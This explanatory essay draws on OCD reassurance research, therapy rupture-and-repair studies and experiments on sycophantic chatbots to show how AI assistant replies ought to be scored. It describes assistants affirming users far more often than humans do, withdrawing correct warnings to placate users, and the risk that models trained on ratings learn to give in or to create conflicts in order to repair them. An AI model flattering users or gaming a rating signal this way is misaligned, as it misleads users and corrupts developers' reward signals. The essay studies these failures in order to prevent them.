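Withholding reassurance, like challenging someone, can help even though the person may dislike it. Some anxious people ask the same question repeatedly, and reassuring them can make the problem worse, however kind it seems. The clearest case is obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts cause distress and the person tries to reduce it by repeating an action, such as checking or asking for reassurance.

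Suppose a woman drives home and worries that she may have hit a cyclist without noticing. She asks an assistant whether that is possible. It says she would almost certainly have felt or heard a collision, and she feels better. Ten minutes later she remembers that the radio was on and asks again. Because asking brought relief, she is likely to ask sooner the next time the thought comes. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. She also never finds out what would have happened if she had not asked.

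*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains the last part with a current theory of how exposure therapy works. In exposure and response prevention, the standard psychological treatment for OCD, patients deliberately face what they fear without the checking or asking that normally relieves the fear. The woman might drive the same route and go home without looking at the news. She expects the dread to become unbearable, or the police to arrive. When neither happens, she forms a new memory of safety that competes with the old fear. The bigger the gap between what she expected and what happened, the more she should learn. Reassurance ends her uncertainty before she can see that gap, so she has less to learn from.

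The assistant's answers in this example are not sycophantic, because the facts support them, and a reward for accuracy would score every one highly. User ratings would also miss the problem. If she asks 12 times in an evening and is relieved each time, the assistant may get 12 high ratings, while an assistant that helped her stop after the second question might get one high rating and one poor one. Someone can see the problem only by looking at the answers together.

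Most reassurance does no such harm. In *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD*, written for the International OCD Foundation, psychologist Karr (2026) points out that reassurance from a friend or an expert can reduce distress and help people move forward. In OCD, the relief is brief and the doubt comes back, so the person has to ask again. So the same words can help one person and be part of a compulsion for another.

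Therapy clients value comfort too. In *Client-Identified Impacts of Helpful and Hindering Events in Psychotherapy*, Ladmanová, Řiháček and Timulak combined 17 studies in which clients described the most helpful or unhelpful moments of a session just after it. Clients reported relief in 15 studies, feeling understood in 15 and gaining a new perspective on themselves in all 17. The relief usually came after they had talked about something painful, which is different from hearing that a feared event will not happen. Unhelpful effects included a lack of guidance and feeling emotionally overwhelmed, so a therapist can also fail clients by offering too little or pressing too hard.

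### What trials of exposure and parent training found

Exposure has strong support from trials. In a 2005 trial by Edna Foa and colleagues, 62% of the adults with OCD who began exposure were much or very much improved after 12 weeks, compared with 8% of those who took a placebo. The treatment is demanding, and eight of the 29 people who began it left before the end. A 2016 meta-analysis by Clarissa Ong and colleagues found a lower average dropout rate for OCD, roughly 15%, which was similar to the rate in the comparison treatments.

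Patients in trials of exposure therapy had agreed to be uncomfortable and had been told why. Some people who would have hated exposure refused it and never entered a trial. An assistant that abruptly stops answering causes the discomfort without offering the explanation, the plan or the therapist, so the success of exposure therapy is not evidence that stopping this way would help.

Research on families is closer to an assistant's situation, because relatives are usually the ones asked for reassurance. Family accommodation means what relatives do to spare someone anxiety, such as answering repeated questions or speaking for a shy child. *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety* notes that families accommodate more when a child's anxiety is more severe. This alone doesn't show that accommodation makes children anxious, since parents of a very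 frightened child have more reason to step in.

A randomised trial by Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, gives better evidence. It compared two treatments for 124 anxious children. In one group, therapists gave the children cognitive-behavioural therapy, a standard treatment that teaches people to cope with worries and face their fears. Their parents received only information about the therapy, according to *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*, Hicklin's summary for the US National Institutes of Health. In the other group, therapists treated only the parents, using a programme called SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions).

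SPACE usually takes 12 weekly sessions. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the plan for a later study of the programme, describes what parents learn. They first practise responses that acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that the child can cope. They then choose one accommodation to change, tell the child about the plan in a letter, and keep to it. Once they have reduced that accommodation, they pick another.

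The children whose parents had the SPACE training did about as well as those who had therapy themselves. Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* reports that evaluators who did not know which treatment the children had received found significant improvement in 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the therapy group. The trial tested whether SPACE was not meaningfully worse than therapy, so those figures don't establish that it was better. The trial also had no untreated group, and some of the children might have improved without treatment.

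Parents in the SPACE trial became more supportive as they accommodated less, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these changes. It gives no support for withholding reassurance coldly. Parents also know their child, can see what happens next and can change the plan.

Parents and children rated both treatments as highly satisfactory. This suggests that people don't necessarily resent someone who stops reassuring them, at least when that person is warm and has warned them beforehand. But Lebowitz and colleagues asked about the treatment as a whole. A child might have given a very different rating on the first night a parent declined to answer, and users usually rate an assistant at moments like that.

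### Reassurance from chatbots

A relative who gets the same question for the tenth time will probably become tired or impatient, and may eventually refuse to answer. Zaboski and colleagues argue that chatbots remove many of these limits. They answer at once, sound certain, can tailor the answer to the exact fear, take almost no effort to ask and don't get tired. In some cases a chatbot might also take the fear too seriously and list unlikely ways it could come true. These are reasonable predictions from the research on families, but Zaboski and colleagues state that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with the learning that exposure depends on.

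There is some evidence that people with OCD use chatbots compulsively. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from an online forum for people with OCD, and classified 31 as describing compulsions that involved AI. People used chatbots to seek reassurance, to confess and to make decisions. One person thought their friends saw them as recovered, because the questions now went to ChatGPT instead. Another said that a web search also gives reassurance but can't address the details as ChatGPT does. Someone who wasn't looking for reassurance was drawn into a new worry by an AI answer at the top of ordinary search results.

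Barkhuff's sample was not random, and only one person coded it. People who post about AI on an OCD forum are probably more likely to have had trouble with it, so the 31 posts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The posters' experiences also varied. One wrote that reassurance from AI always ended a spiral, though this may have been true only for the first hour. ChatGPT had refused to keep reassuring another, and a chatbot had apparently encouraged a third to carry out compulsions.

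*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an automated audit that tested chatbots with simulated users, whose five vulnerabilities included OCD. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that the researchers ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots and found that the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns. There were 30 user profiles, so each chatbot had an average of three conversations with each profile. The conversations lasted at most ten turns, so the audit could show a chatbot giving reassurance repeatedly but not whether a real person would come back the next day more anxious.

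*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is a three-year first-person study of using ChatGPT during panic attacks. The author found that an answer could be reassuring and still leave a wish to check again. Over time, the author moved from searching for serious illnesses towards recognising familiar symptoms and getting on with things, though one person's recollections can't establish how much ChatGPT contributed. The study proposes a useful design goal that it calls closure, which means helping someone stop repeatedly checking their body or asking for reassurance. Measuring closure would mean tracking whether the same worry returns in later conversations, and separating anxious checking from measurements that a doctor has asked for.

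### Recognising when another answer won't help

Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer repeated questions, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. A simple rule like this would also affect many people who do not have OCD. Someone may repeat a question because the first answer was confusing, because they have a poor memory, or because something has changed. A man who asked about chest pain yesterday and now says it has spread to his arm needs urgent medical help, and an assistant should not treat his message as another request for reassurance.

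The assistant would do better to look for several signs together: the user returns to the same feared event, offers no new facts, seems to have understood an earlier answer, and felt relief that did not last. Even then it may miss the pattern, because the user can rephrase the question or start a new conversation. It can describe what it has seen, but it shouldn't diagnose anyone.

Users can help by saying in advance what they want. Sheppard Pratt, a US psychiatric hospital, suggests that people with OCD give their chatbot a standing instruction not to offer reassurance or certainty. If a person later begs for an exception, the chatbot should normally give more weight to the earlier request than to the plea, unless there is a new reason for concern.

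For a user who has given no such instruction, the assistant could start with the combination that parents learn in SPACE. When the woman asks about the cyclist for the sixth time, it might reply: "This worry keeps coming back, and my answers only seem to help for a few minutes, so I don't think another one would do you much good. I know it's hard to leave it there, but I think you can. What were you going to do this evening?" It could also mention that this kind of worry has effective treatments. If she then wants to talk about how frightened she is, the assistant should listen, since declining to answer one question is no reason to end the conversation.

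Misjudging when to withhold reassurance carries a real risk. One person in Barkhuff's sample had turned to AI for reassurance because they believed they might otherwise hurt themselves. Someone in that state needs immediate support and help reaching another person before they work on tolerating uncertainty.

The table shows when each kind of response seems to fit. Randomised trials support avoiding accusation and using exposure as a treatment. The conditions for an assistant are a judgement based on that research, and trials with AI users could change them.

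| Response | When it fits | What the assistant does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The person is upset and wants to be heard, or is asking about a fear for the first time | Acknowledges the feeling and answers any factual question accurately | Sympathy turns into endorsement of a doubtful claim |
| Explore | A plan seems to conflict with something the person wants, and nobody is in immediate danger | Puts both aims to the person and asks what they make of them | The question is a disguised accusation, or the assistant avoids giving an opinion |
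| Disagree | The person has an important fact wrong, asks for an honest opinion, or may harm someone | Says so briefly, gives the reason and makes no comment on the person's character | The assistant has heard only one side and is mistaken |
| Decline to reassure again | The same fear has returned with no new facts, and earlier answers brought only brief relief | Describes the pattern kindly, expresses confidence and suggests something to do next | The assistant misses a real danger or leaves someone in crisis without help |

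## Scoring conversations that go through conflict

Even a tactful disagreement can upset someone. A developer who scores every reply separately will count the upset as a failure, even if the person and the assistant then sort it out and the conversation as a whole goes well. Therapy researchers call a strain or breakdown in the working alliance a rupture, and restoring collaboration a repair. For more than thirty years they have studied whether clients who go through both end up better off.

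### Withdrawal and confrontation

A client who feels hurt or misunderstood may go quiet, give minimal answers or change the subject, which is called a withdrawal rupture. Eubanks, Wallner Samstag and Muran (2022), in *Rupture and Repair in Psychotherapy*, also count appeasement as withdrawal, such as grudgingly going along with the therapist to avoid a conflict. In a confrontation rupture, the client criticises the therapist, rejects a suggestion or tries to take control. "Confrontation" here refers to the client's behaviour, not the counsellor's as in the research on addiction treatment. Many ruptures mix the two kinds, and therapists can withdraw or attack as well.

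Suppose a therapist suggests that a man's drinking is one reason his wife is leaving. If he says "You sound exactly like her", the rupture is obvious. If he says "Yeah, you're probably right" and starts talking about his car, the therapist could easily miss the rupture. An assistant is even more likely to miss it, because it can't see his face and people also often end good conversations with a few polite words.

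### How researchers detect ruptures

The simplest way to detect conflict is to ask the patient. In *Session-to-Session Effects of Alliance Ruptures in Outpatient CBT* (2018), Rubel, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues followed 1,210 patients of 147 therapists at a German clinic. After each session, patients rated from 1 to 5 how much tension, misunderstanding or disagreement they had felt with the therapist. Any answer above 1 counted as a rupture, and patients who reported one then rated how far they and the therapist had resolved the problem by the end of the session. About half the patients reported at least one rupture during treatment, which lasted 35 sessions on average.

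Patients tend to report fewer ruptures than their therapists do. In a study described in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011), 37% of patients and 56% of therapists reported a rupture during the first six sessions. In *Can We Agree We Just Had a Rupture* (Zilcha-Mano, Eubanks and colleagues, 2020), a study of 162 pairs of patients and therapists, therapists again reported more ruptures, especially if they had trained to look for them. Therapists who reported more ruptures than their patients did also tended to track changes in their patients' ratings more closely, so they were probably not just imagining problems.

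Trained observers working from recordings or transcripts find even more ruptures. In a study of 151 sessions with five patients, the patients reported ruptures in 42% of sessions and observers found signs of them in 77%, with no significant association between the two. *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* (Muran, 2019) reports that observers using two scales found withdrawal in every session and confrontation in between 43% and 91% of sessions. If withdrawal is present in every session, its presence can't separate good sessions from bad ones. A withdrawal detector built on these definitions might flag nearly every conversation.

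Researchers can also look for dips in the alliance scores that clients give after each session. The table shows invented scores for one client, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

One well-known rule comes from *Levels and Patterns of the Therapeutic Alliance in Brief Psychotherapy* (Stevens, Muran and colleagues, 2007). It defines a rupture as a fall in score of at least one point, and a repair as a return to within 0.25 points of the earlier level in three to five sessions. This client's score falls by 1.2 points in session 4, which counts as a rupture. For a repair, her score must reach 5.65 (5.9 − 0.25). It stays below that in sessions 5 and 6 but reaches 5.7 in session 7, three sessions after the drop, so the rupture counts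 as repaired. The fall of 0.8 in session 9 is too small to count as another rupture.

Another rule compares each score with the client's own average. Her average is about 5.5 and her standard deviation about 0.4, so a limit of 1.5 standard deviations below average is about 4.9. This also picks out only session 4. But for a client who nearly always scores 6.8, a fall to 6.1 could cross the limit, though it would not count under the one-point rule. A third rule counts any fall, so it would include session 9. The choice of rule therefore affects how many ruptures a study finds. In the studies Muran reviews, the share of cases with a repaired rupture ranges from 15% to 81%, although the studies also differed in their treatments and in how often they measured the alliance.

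Looking for score dips also misses some ruptures. In session 8, the client might have accused her therapist of taking her mother's side, sorted it out before the end, and given the session 5.9. The one-point rule would also miss a slow slide from 5.9 to 5.3 to 4.7. Muran raises a more basic doubt about whether clients' ratings measure alliance or compliance, because an early study found that friendly, submissive patients reported better alliances. An assistant's most accommodating users may likewise give high ratings to conversations in which they never said what they thought.

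### What the two meta-analyses compared

Safran and colleagues combined three studies with a total of 148 patients. Patients who had a rupture followed by a repair tended to have better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.24 and a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.39. The correlations in the three studies were 0.19, 0.26 and 0.39. The highest came from the smallest study, which had 25 patients and was the only one with a statistically significant result on its own. The analysis compared patients who had a repaired rupture with patients without one. The second group could include both people who never had a rupture and people whose ruptures stayed unrepaired, so the correlation mixes two different comparisons.

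Eubanks, Muran and Safran published an update in 2018 covering 11 studies and 1,314 patients. According to a later book chapter, also called *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), this analysis compared patients whose ruptures had been repaired with those whose ruptures had not. The correlation was 0.29 (plausible range 0.10 to 0.47), and the standardised difference was 0.62. A randomly chosen patient from the repaired group would therefore do better than one from the unrepaired group about 67% of the time.

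Two other accounts, Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) and *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology*, say that the comparison group also included therapy without ruptures. If the chapter is right, the update shows that patients did better when a rupture was repaired, but not whether they would have done better still without one. If the comparison group was mixed, a single average still couldn't separate the effect of avoiding a rupture from the effect of leaving one unrepaired.

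### Whether repair beats a smooth course

Some researchers make the stronger claim that ruptures and their repair can produce a better outcome. Muran is reported as saying this in *The Gift of Rupture* (Freeman, 2025), an interview. The claim is plausible, because a client who has always expected anger to end a relationship might learn a lot from getting angry with a therapist who stays calm and interested.

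A study by Larsson and colleagues, included in Muran's review, tested the claim more directly. Of 605 courses of therapy in primary care, 451 had no rupture, 89 had a repaired rupture and 65 had an unrepaired one. Clients with unrepaired ruptures did worst. In longer treatments, clients with repaired ruptures did better than those with none.

But improvement may also make it easier for patients to repair a rupture. Someone who is sleeping well again and getting on better with their partner has more patience for a clumsy remark and more reason to forgive the therapist. Patients who leave after a rupture also have no later sessions in which to repair it, so the unrepaired group may include many people who missed much of their treatment.

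Chance can also produce a V-shaped dip. If a client gives an unusually low rating because she has a headache, her next ratings will probably be closer to normal even though nobody repaired anything. Such dips wouldn't by themselves make repair look helpful, but they would add noise to the comparison and make it hard to know what the repaired group had in common.

Rubel and colleagues test short-term effects better because they compared each patient with that patient's own usual level. Sessions with a rupture were followed by worse symptoms and a weaker alliance at the next session. Neither outcome differed detectably with how fully patients felt the therapist had repaired the rupture by the end of the session. When both patient and therapist noticed the rupture, symptoms were especially bad at the next session, but the alliance suffered less than when only one of them noticed. Perhaps these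 were the bigger ruptures, and noticing them gave the therapist a chance to mend the relationship. The treatment was cognitive-behavioural therapy, which does not treat repair as a main way of helping people, and the benefits of a repair could take more than a week to appear.

Ruptures are also associated with worse outcomes on average. In *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) combined four studies with 301 clients and found a correlation of −0.21 between ruptures and outcomes. They could not separate repaired from unrepaired ruptures, and they note that clients who are doing badly may be more likely to fall out with their therapists.

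However, a smooth course does not guarantee improvement. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* (Bloch-Elkouby, Eubanks and colleagues, 2019) describes a 60-year-old man who formed a strong alliance with his therapist after some early difficulties and was highly satisfied. By the end, both his symptoms and his problems with other people had reliably worsened. He blamed the ending of the therapy, and he may have been right. The researchers chose his case because he had deteriorated, so it shows only that a good relationship and a bad result can occur together.

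The evidence supports repairing a rupture after it happens, though less strongly than the meta-analyses alone suggest. It does not support training an assistant to cause ruptures.

### Training therapists in repair

If repair itself helps clients, therapists trained in it should get better results. Safran and colleagues found that clients of trained therapists improved a lot during treatment, but many clients improve anyway. In seven studies with control groups, covering 343 patients, the correlation between training and outcome was only 0.15, and it fell to 0.11 without one study that had compared treatment with a waiting list.

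The update also found a correlation of 0.11, based on six studies with 276 trainees, but the result was not statistically significant (plausible range −0.09 to 0.30). A correlation of that size would mean that a randomly chosen client of a trained therapist did better than a client of an untrained one about 56% of the time. The link was stronger in brief treatments, in training closer to cognitive-behavioural therapy and in samples with fewer personality disorders. In one study of training, therapists' skills got worse in some respects, and most of them didn't reach basic competence in the method they were learning.

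Alliance-focused training seems to change what happens in sessions. Muran describes a study in which therapists began this training partway through a 30-session treatment. The therapists became more affirming and less controlling, and their patients became more expressive and less inclined to appease them. If an assistant and its users changed in the same way, a developer who only counted complaints might see more of them and conclude that the assistant had got worse.

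Gumz, Kästner and colleagues (2025), in *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach*, describe the existing evidence as promising for dropout but unclear for symptoms. They have designed a much larger trial, with 120 trainee therapists and 240 patients with depression. It will randomly assign the therapists to repair training or ordinary training and mainly compare patients' symptoms after 20 weeks.

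Muran, who helped found this field, calls the evidence on training mixed. He asks whether a low alliance score indicates a rupture, whether all ruptures matter, and what a V-shaped dip shows. He thinks repair both causes change and makes other treatment possible. His account of how repair works is based on 16 sessions from eight cases, and he regrets that nobody has confirmed it on a large scale.

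### The steps of a repair

Therapists disagree about the details of repairing a rupture, but most accounts include similar steps. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists inviting the client to discuss the problem, exploring and validating the client's experience of it, and accepting at least some responsibility for it. The therapist has to notice the rupture first, and afterwards the two need to return to what the client came for.

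Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has saved exactly enough for the deposit on a flat she hopes to buy in March. Her brother wants to borrow £5,000 until the summer, and she asks for help writing a message to say yes. The assistant replies:

"That would be a mistake. You'd be £5,000 short in March, and your brother's finances aren't your problem."

She answers that it knows nothing about her family. The assistant should notice that she is objecting to the remark about her brother, not to the arithmetic. It can acknowledge this, own its part and ask what it has missed:

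"I was dismissive about your brother, and I'm sorry. He obviously matters to you. What would it mean to you to help him with this?"

She explains that he looked after her for months when she was ill. The assistant can then return to her goal:

"I can see why you want to support him. But lending him the full £5,000 would still leave you short in March. Would you rather put off the flat, lend him less, or help in some other way?"

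The assistant apologises for the dismissive remark but not for the warning, which was correct. It also leaves the decision with her.

Many ruptures need less than this. A plain "Sorry, I misread that" will often be enough, and an assistant that discussed its relationship with the user after every sharp reply would be exhausting. In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) propose that therapists decide how much repair work to do with each client, including none for some, but they say future research needs to test this.

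Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) report that attempts to change a client's thinking or behaviour were generally rated less effective during a rupture but effective in later sessions. A therapist can therefore leave a difficult point until a later session. An assistant may never hear from the user again, so it should normally return to an important point before the conversation ends.

### When a repair is only giving in

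The assistant could have ended the argument much faster:

"You're right, I'm sorry. Family comes first, and it's generous of you to help him. Here's a message you could send."

The woman would probably be pleased. Her ratings would fall after the warning and recover after the apology, which dip-based rules count as a repair. But the assistant has dropped a correct warning because she disliked it, and she may now lose the flat.

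Some therapists' repair methods can look like backing down. Safran and colleagues give the example of a therapist who challenges a patient's way of thinking, meets resistance, and shifts to validating the patient's experience. This can be sensible, because the therapist has not endorsed the belief and can raise the matter again. An assistant trained on ratings might learn to back down when a user resists, but not to return to the matter later.

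Eubanks and colleagues describe several ways to settle a disagreement about a therapy task. A therapist may quietly alter an exercise that the client is reluctant to do, or ask what is getting in the way and work with the client to devise another. The therapist may also explain better why the exercise is useful, and the two then agree to do it as first proposed. This last way is the best model for an assistant whose point was right but badly explained.

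Their definition of withdrawal also fits the assistant's retreat. A therapist who appeases a client to avoid conflict has withdrawn from the work, even if the client feels better. By that definition, the assistant's apology to the woman is a second rupture, although she experiences it as a repair.

An assistant is sometimes right to change its mind. If the woman had replied that a £5,000 bonus was certain to arrive in February, the assistant should have withdrawn the warning. So when an assistant withdraws a warning, a judge has to check whether the user gave it a new fact or a good argument, because the user's annoyance alone can't justify the change.

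### Scoring the whole conversation

The table compares four ways the assistant could have handled the woman's request, each with three replies. In the tactful version, the assistant mentions the shortfall at the start without criticising her brother, and then helps her weigh the options. The liking scores are invented ratings out of 10 that she might give after each reply.

| Version | Liking after each reply | Average liking | Rise from first to last | Whole conversation (out of 6) |
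|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees from the start | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Warns tactfully | 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 2 | 6 |
| Warns clumsily, then repairs | 3, 6, 7 | 5.3 | 4 | 5 |
| Warns clumsily, then gives in | 3, 9, 9 | 7.0 | 6 | 1 |

Scoring turn by turn ranks agreement first and genuine repair last. Using only the final rating is little better, because the two versions that leave her without a warning both get a 9. Rewarding recovery in the ratings would be worse still, because giving in produces the largest rise. An assistant trained that way could also learn to offend people so that it could make up with them.

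The last column comes from three questions about the whole conversation, each worth up to two points:

- Was the important information correct, and did the assistant still stand by it at the end?
- Did the assistant treat her and her brother with respect throughout?
- Did it help her reconcile buying the flat with helping her brother?

The tactful version gets full marks. The repaired version loses one point for the remark about her brother, so causing a rupture and repairing it never scores better than avoiding needless offence. Agreeing from the start earns only two points, both for respect. Giving in earns only one point, because the assistant was rude and then withdrew a warning she needed.

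The scoring doesn't penalise a dip in liking for its own sake. If the woman had been just as angry at the tactful warning and had rated the replies 3, 4 and 5, that version would still get 6. A developer should still look at such dips, because they can reveal a tactless or mistaken reply, but should deduct points only for the fault. How many points to give is a judgement, and for some conversations a false statement about safety should outweigh everything else. Training on one score for several replies is harder than training on a score for each.

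The judge should also consider whether the user really came round. If she had ended with "Fine, whatever you say", the assistant would have stood by its warning, but the collaboration might have broken down. If she had closed the conversation straight after the warning, the judge could still mark the reply but should record the result as unknown.

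## Testing the lessons on people who take advice from AI

Unlike most therapy researchers, AI researchers can randomly assign people to an assistant that agrees with them or one that doesn't. Several teams have recently done this with hundreds or thousands of participants. Their experiments show fairly consistently that people like some agreement, but the results differ on whether it does harm.

### How often assistants side with the user

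In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on the discussion site Reddit or in advice columns. Another model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

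The article's abstract says that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which is easy to misread. For the advice requests in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models averaged 87%. The gap is 48 percentage points, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

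These percentages cover only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, because human checkers could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. This excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies, and 68% of the human ones. As a share of all replies, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user about 19% of the time and people about 12%. By that measure, nine of the 11 models endorsed users more often than people did.

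Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the most popular comment blamed the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster is zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

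Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Reddit is a poor standard because its users tend to be argumentative. They ran a fairer comparison, in which participants discussed how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity, in a live chat with either GPT-5.5 or another participant. Judging the chats with the same prompts as Cheng and colleagues, they found that 87% of the AI advisers explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the person wanted to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. So the gap doesn't depend on using Reddit as the standard, at least for this task. Both kinds of adviser very rarely challenged the person outright.

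### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy to his relatives at Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read an AI reply saying that they were or were not in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds of chat.

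In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

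People still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the assistant 6% to 9% more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward replies that make people less willing to make amends.

However, in the live chats, the researchers had instructed the alternative assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The experiments therefore compare blanket approval with blanket disapproval, not with the advice of an ordinary honest assistant. Some or all of the difference could have arisen because disapproval made people more contrite, rather than because approval made them less so. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

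A later experiment did compare a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with one of the two assistants. After one conversation, the sycophantic group did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral group did. Blame differs from willingness to apologise, so both results can be true. But together they suggest that the disapproving assistant caused part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

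Becoming more willing to apologise isn't always good, either. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, and nobody established who was at fault. A woman whose partner blames her for everything may already apologise too much. The experiments show that an assistant can change how people see a quarrel, but they don't show which assistant left people better off.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of some replies. They detected no difference between warm, chatty replies and plain ones with the same verdict in how they affected people's judgement of the dispute. The verdict did affect people's judgement, which supports separating comfort from endorsement. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its influence, although they rated it lower than an identical reply labelled as human.

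In the live chats, people also rated the quality of the disapproving assistant only about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, even though it was instructed to find fault with them. The drop might be smaller for an assistant that disagreed only when it had good reason.

### Three weeks of agreement, neutrality or challenge

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the most direct test of effects over time. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or no assistant for three weeks. People with an assistant had 12 conversations, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers designed the topics around actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

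All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone. The sycophantic one agreed with the user and supported their reasoning. The neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a second pass through the model removed any leftover praise or validation. The challenging one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

After each session, people in the sycophantic group reported feeling better and more understood than people in the other two groups. They also rated the conversation as more helpful and were more likely to say they would act on the advice. They felt more certain of their views than the challenging group, but not more than the neutral group. A developer choosing an assistant by any of these measures except certainty would have picked the sycophantic one.

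The ratings did not correspond to a lasting improvement in mood. Over the trial, the sycophantic assistant had no detectably different effect on people's emotional well-being than the neutral or the challenging one. This resembles Fort Bragg, where parents preferred a service that got no better results. The trial also does not support the idea that challenging people is good for them, because people given the challenging assistant liked their conversations less and had no measurable gain in mood.

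The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The standardised difference is 0.20, so a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

Ibrahim and colleagues think people were comparing their friends and family with the assistant. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the assistant. In the sycophantic group, this gap was 0.13 points. The gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction between the groups. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign people to feel more or less understood.

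The result on social satisfaction calls for some caution because the difference is small and Ibrahim and colleagues labelled the analysis exploratory, though they had planned it in advance. The main article reports the result only for the sycophantic and neutral groups, not for people who had no assistant, so the neutral assistant may have made people's social lives more satisfying while the sycophantic one had no effect. Three of the four primary outcomes, including intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people, did not differ significantly between these groups. On the fourth, people in the sycophantic group came closer to treating the assistant as an equal of friends and family when they wanted advice.

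In a separate experiment, 500 people each briefly discussed a personal situation with all three assistants, which had neutral labels, and then chose the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic assistant got 54.6% of the choices, well above the one-third expected by chance, and neither of the others got more than about a quarter.

The reasons people gave are more informative than the vote. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A developer who asked only which assistant people preferred would miss these differences.

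### Following advice without feeling better

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what people do after a conversation with an AI. They recruited 2,302 people in the UK, and most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them all returned for a second survey.

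Of the people who had discussed a personal issue with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, while 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies said the same. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect small, agreeable suggestions or people's wish to seem cooperative. But people didn't report following advice only on trivial matters, since 62% of those with the most severe problems also said they had followed it.

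The advice produced no lasting gain in well-being over chatting about hobbies. It lowered well-being at first, which is not very surprising, since most people would rather talk about hobbies than about their debts or their marriage. An assistant trained to maximise mood straight after a conversation might learn to steer people away from discussing their problems.

The advice may still have been useful, since the trial had no group that did not chat and both kinds of conversation could have helped. General well-being is also a blunt measure of advice on, say, asking for a promotion. Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how much the assistant agreed with people, so their trial shows how much the quality of advice matters, but not whether sycophancy makes it worse. If most people act on what an assistant tells them, a mistake in the reward will affect what they do as well as what they think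 of the assistant.

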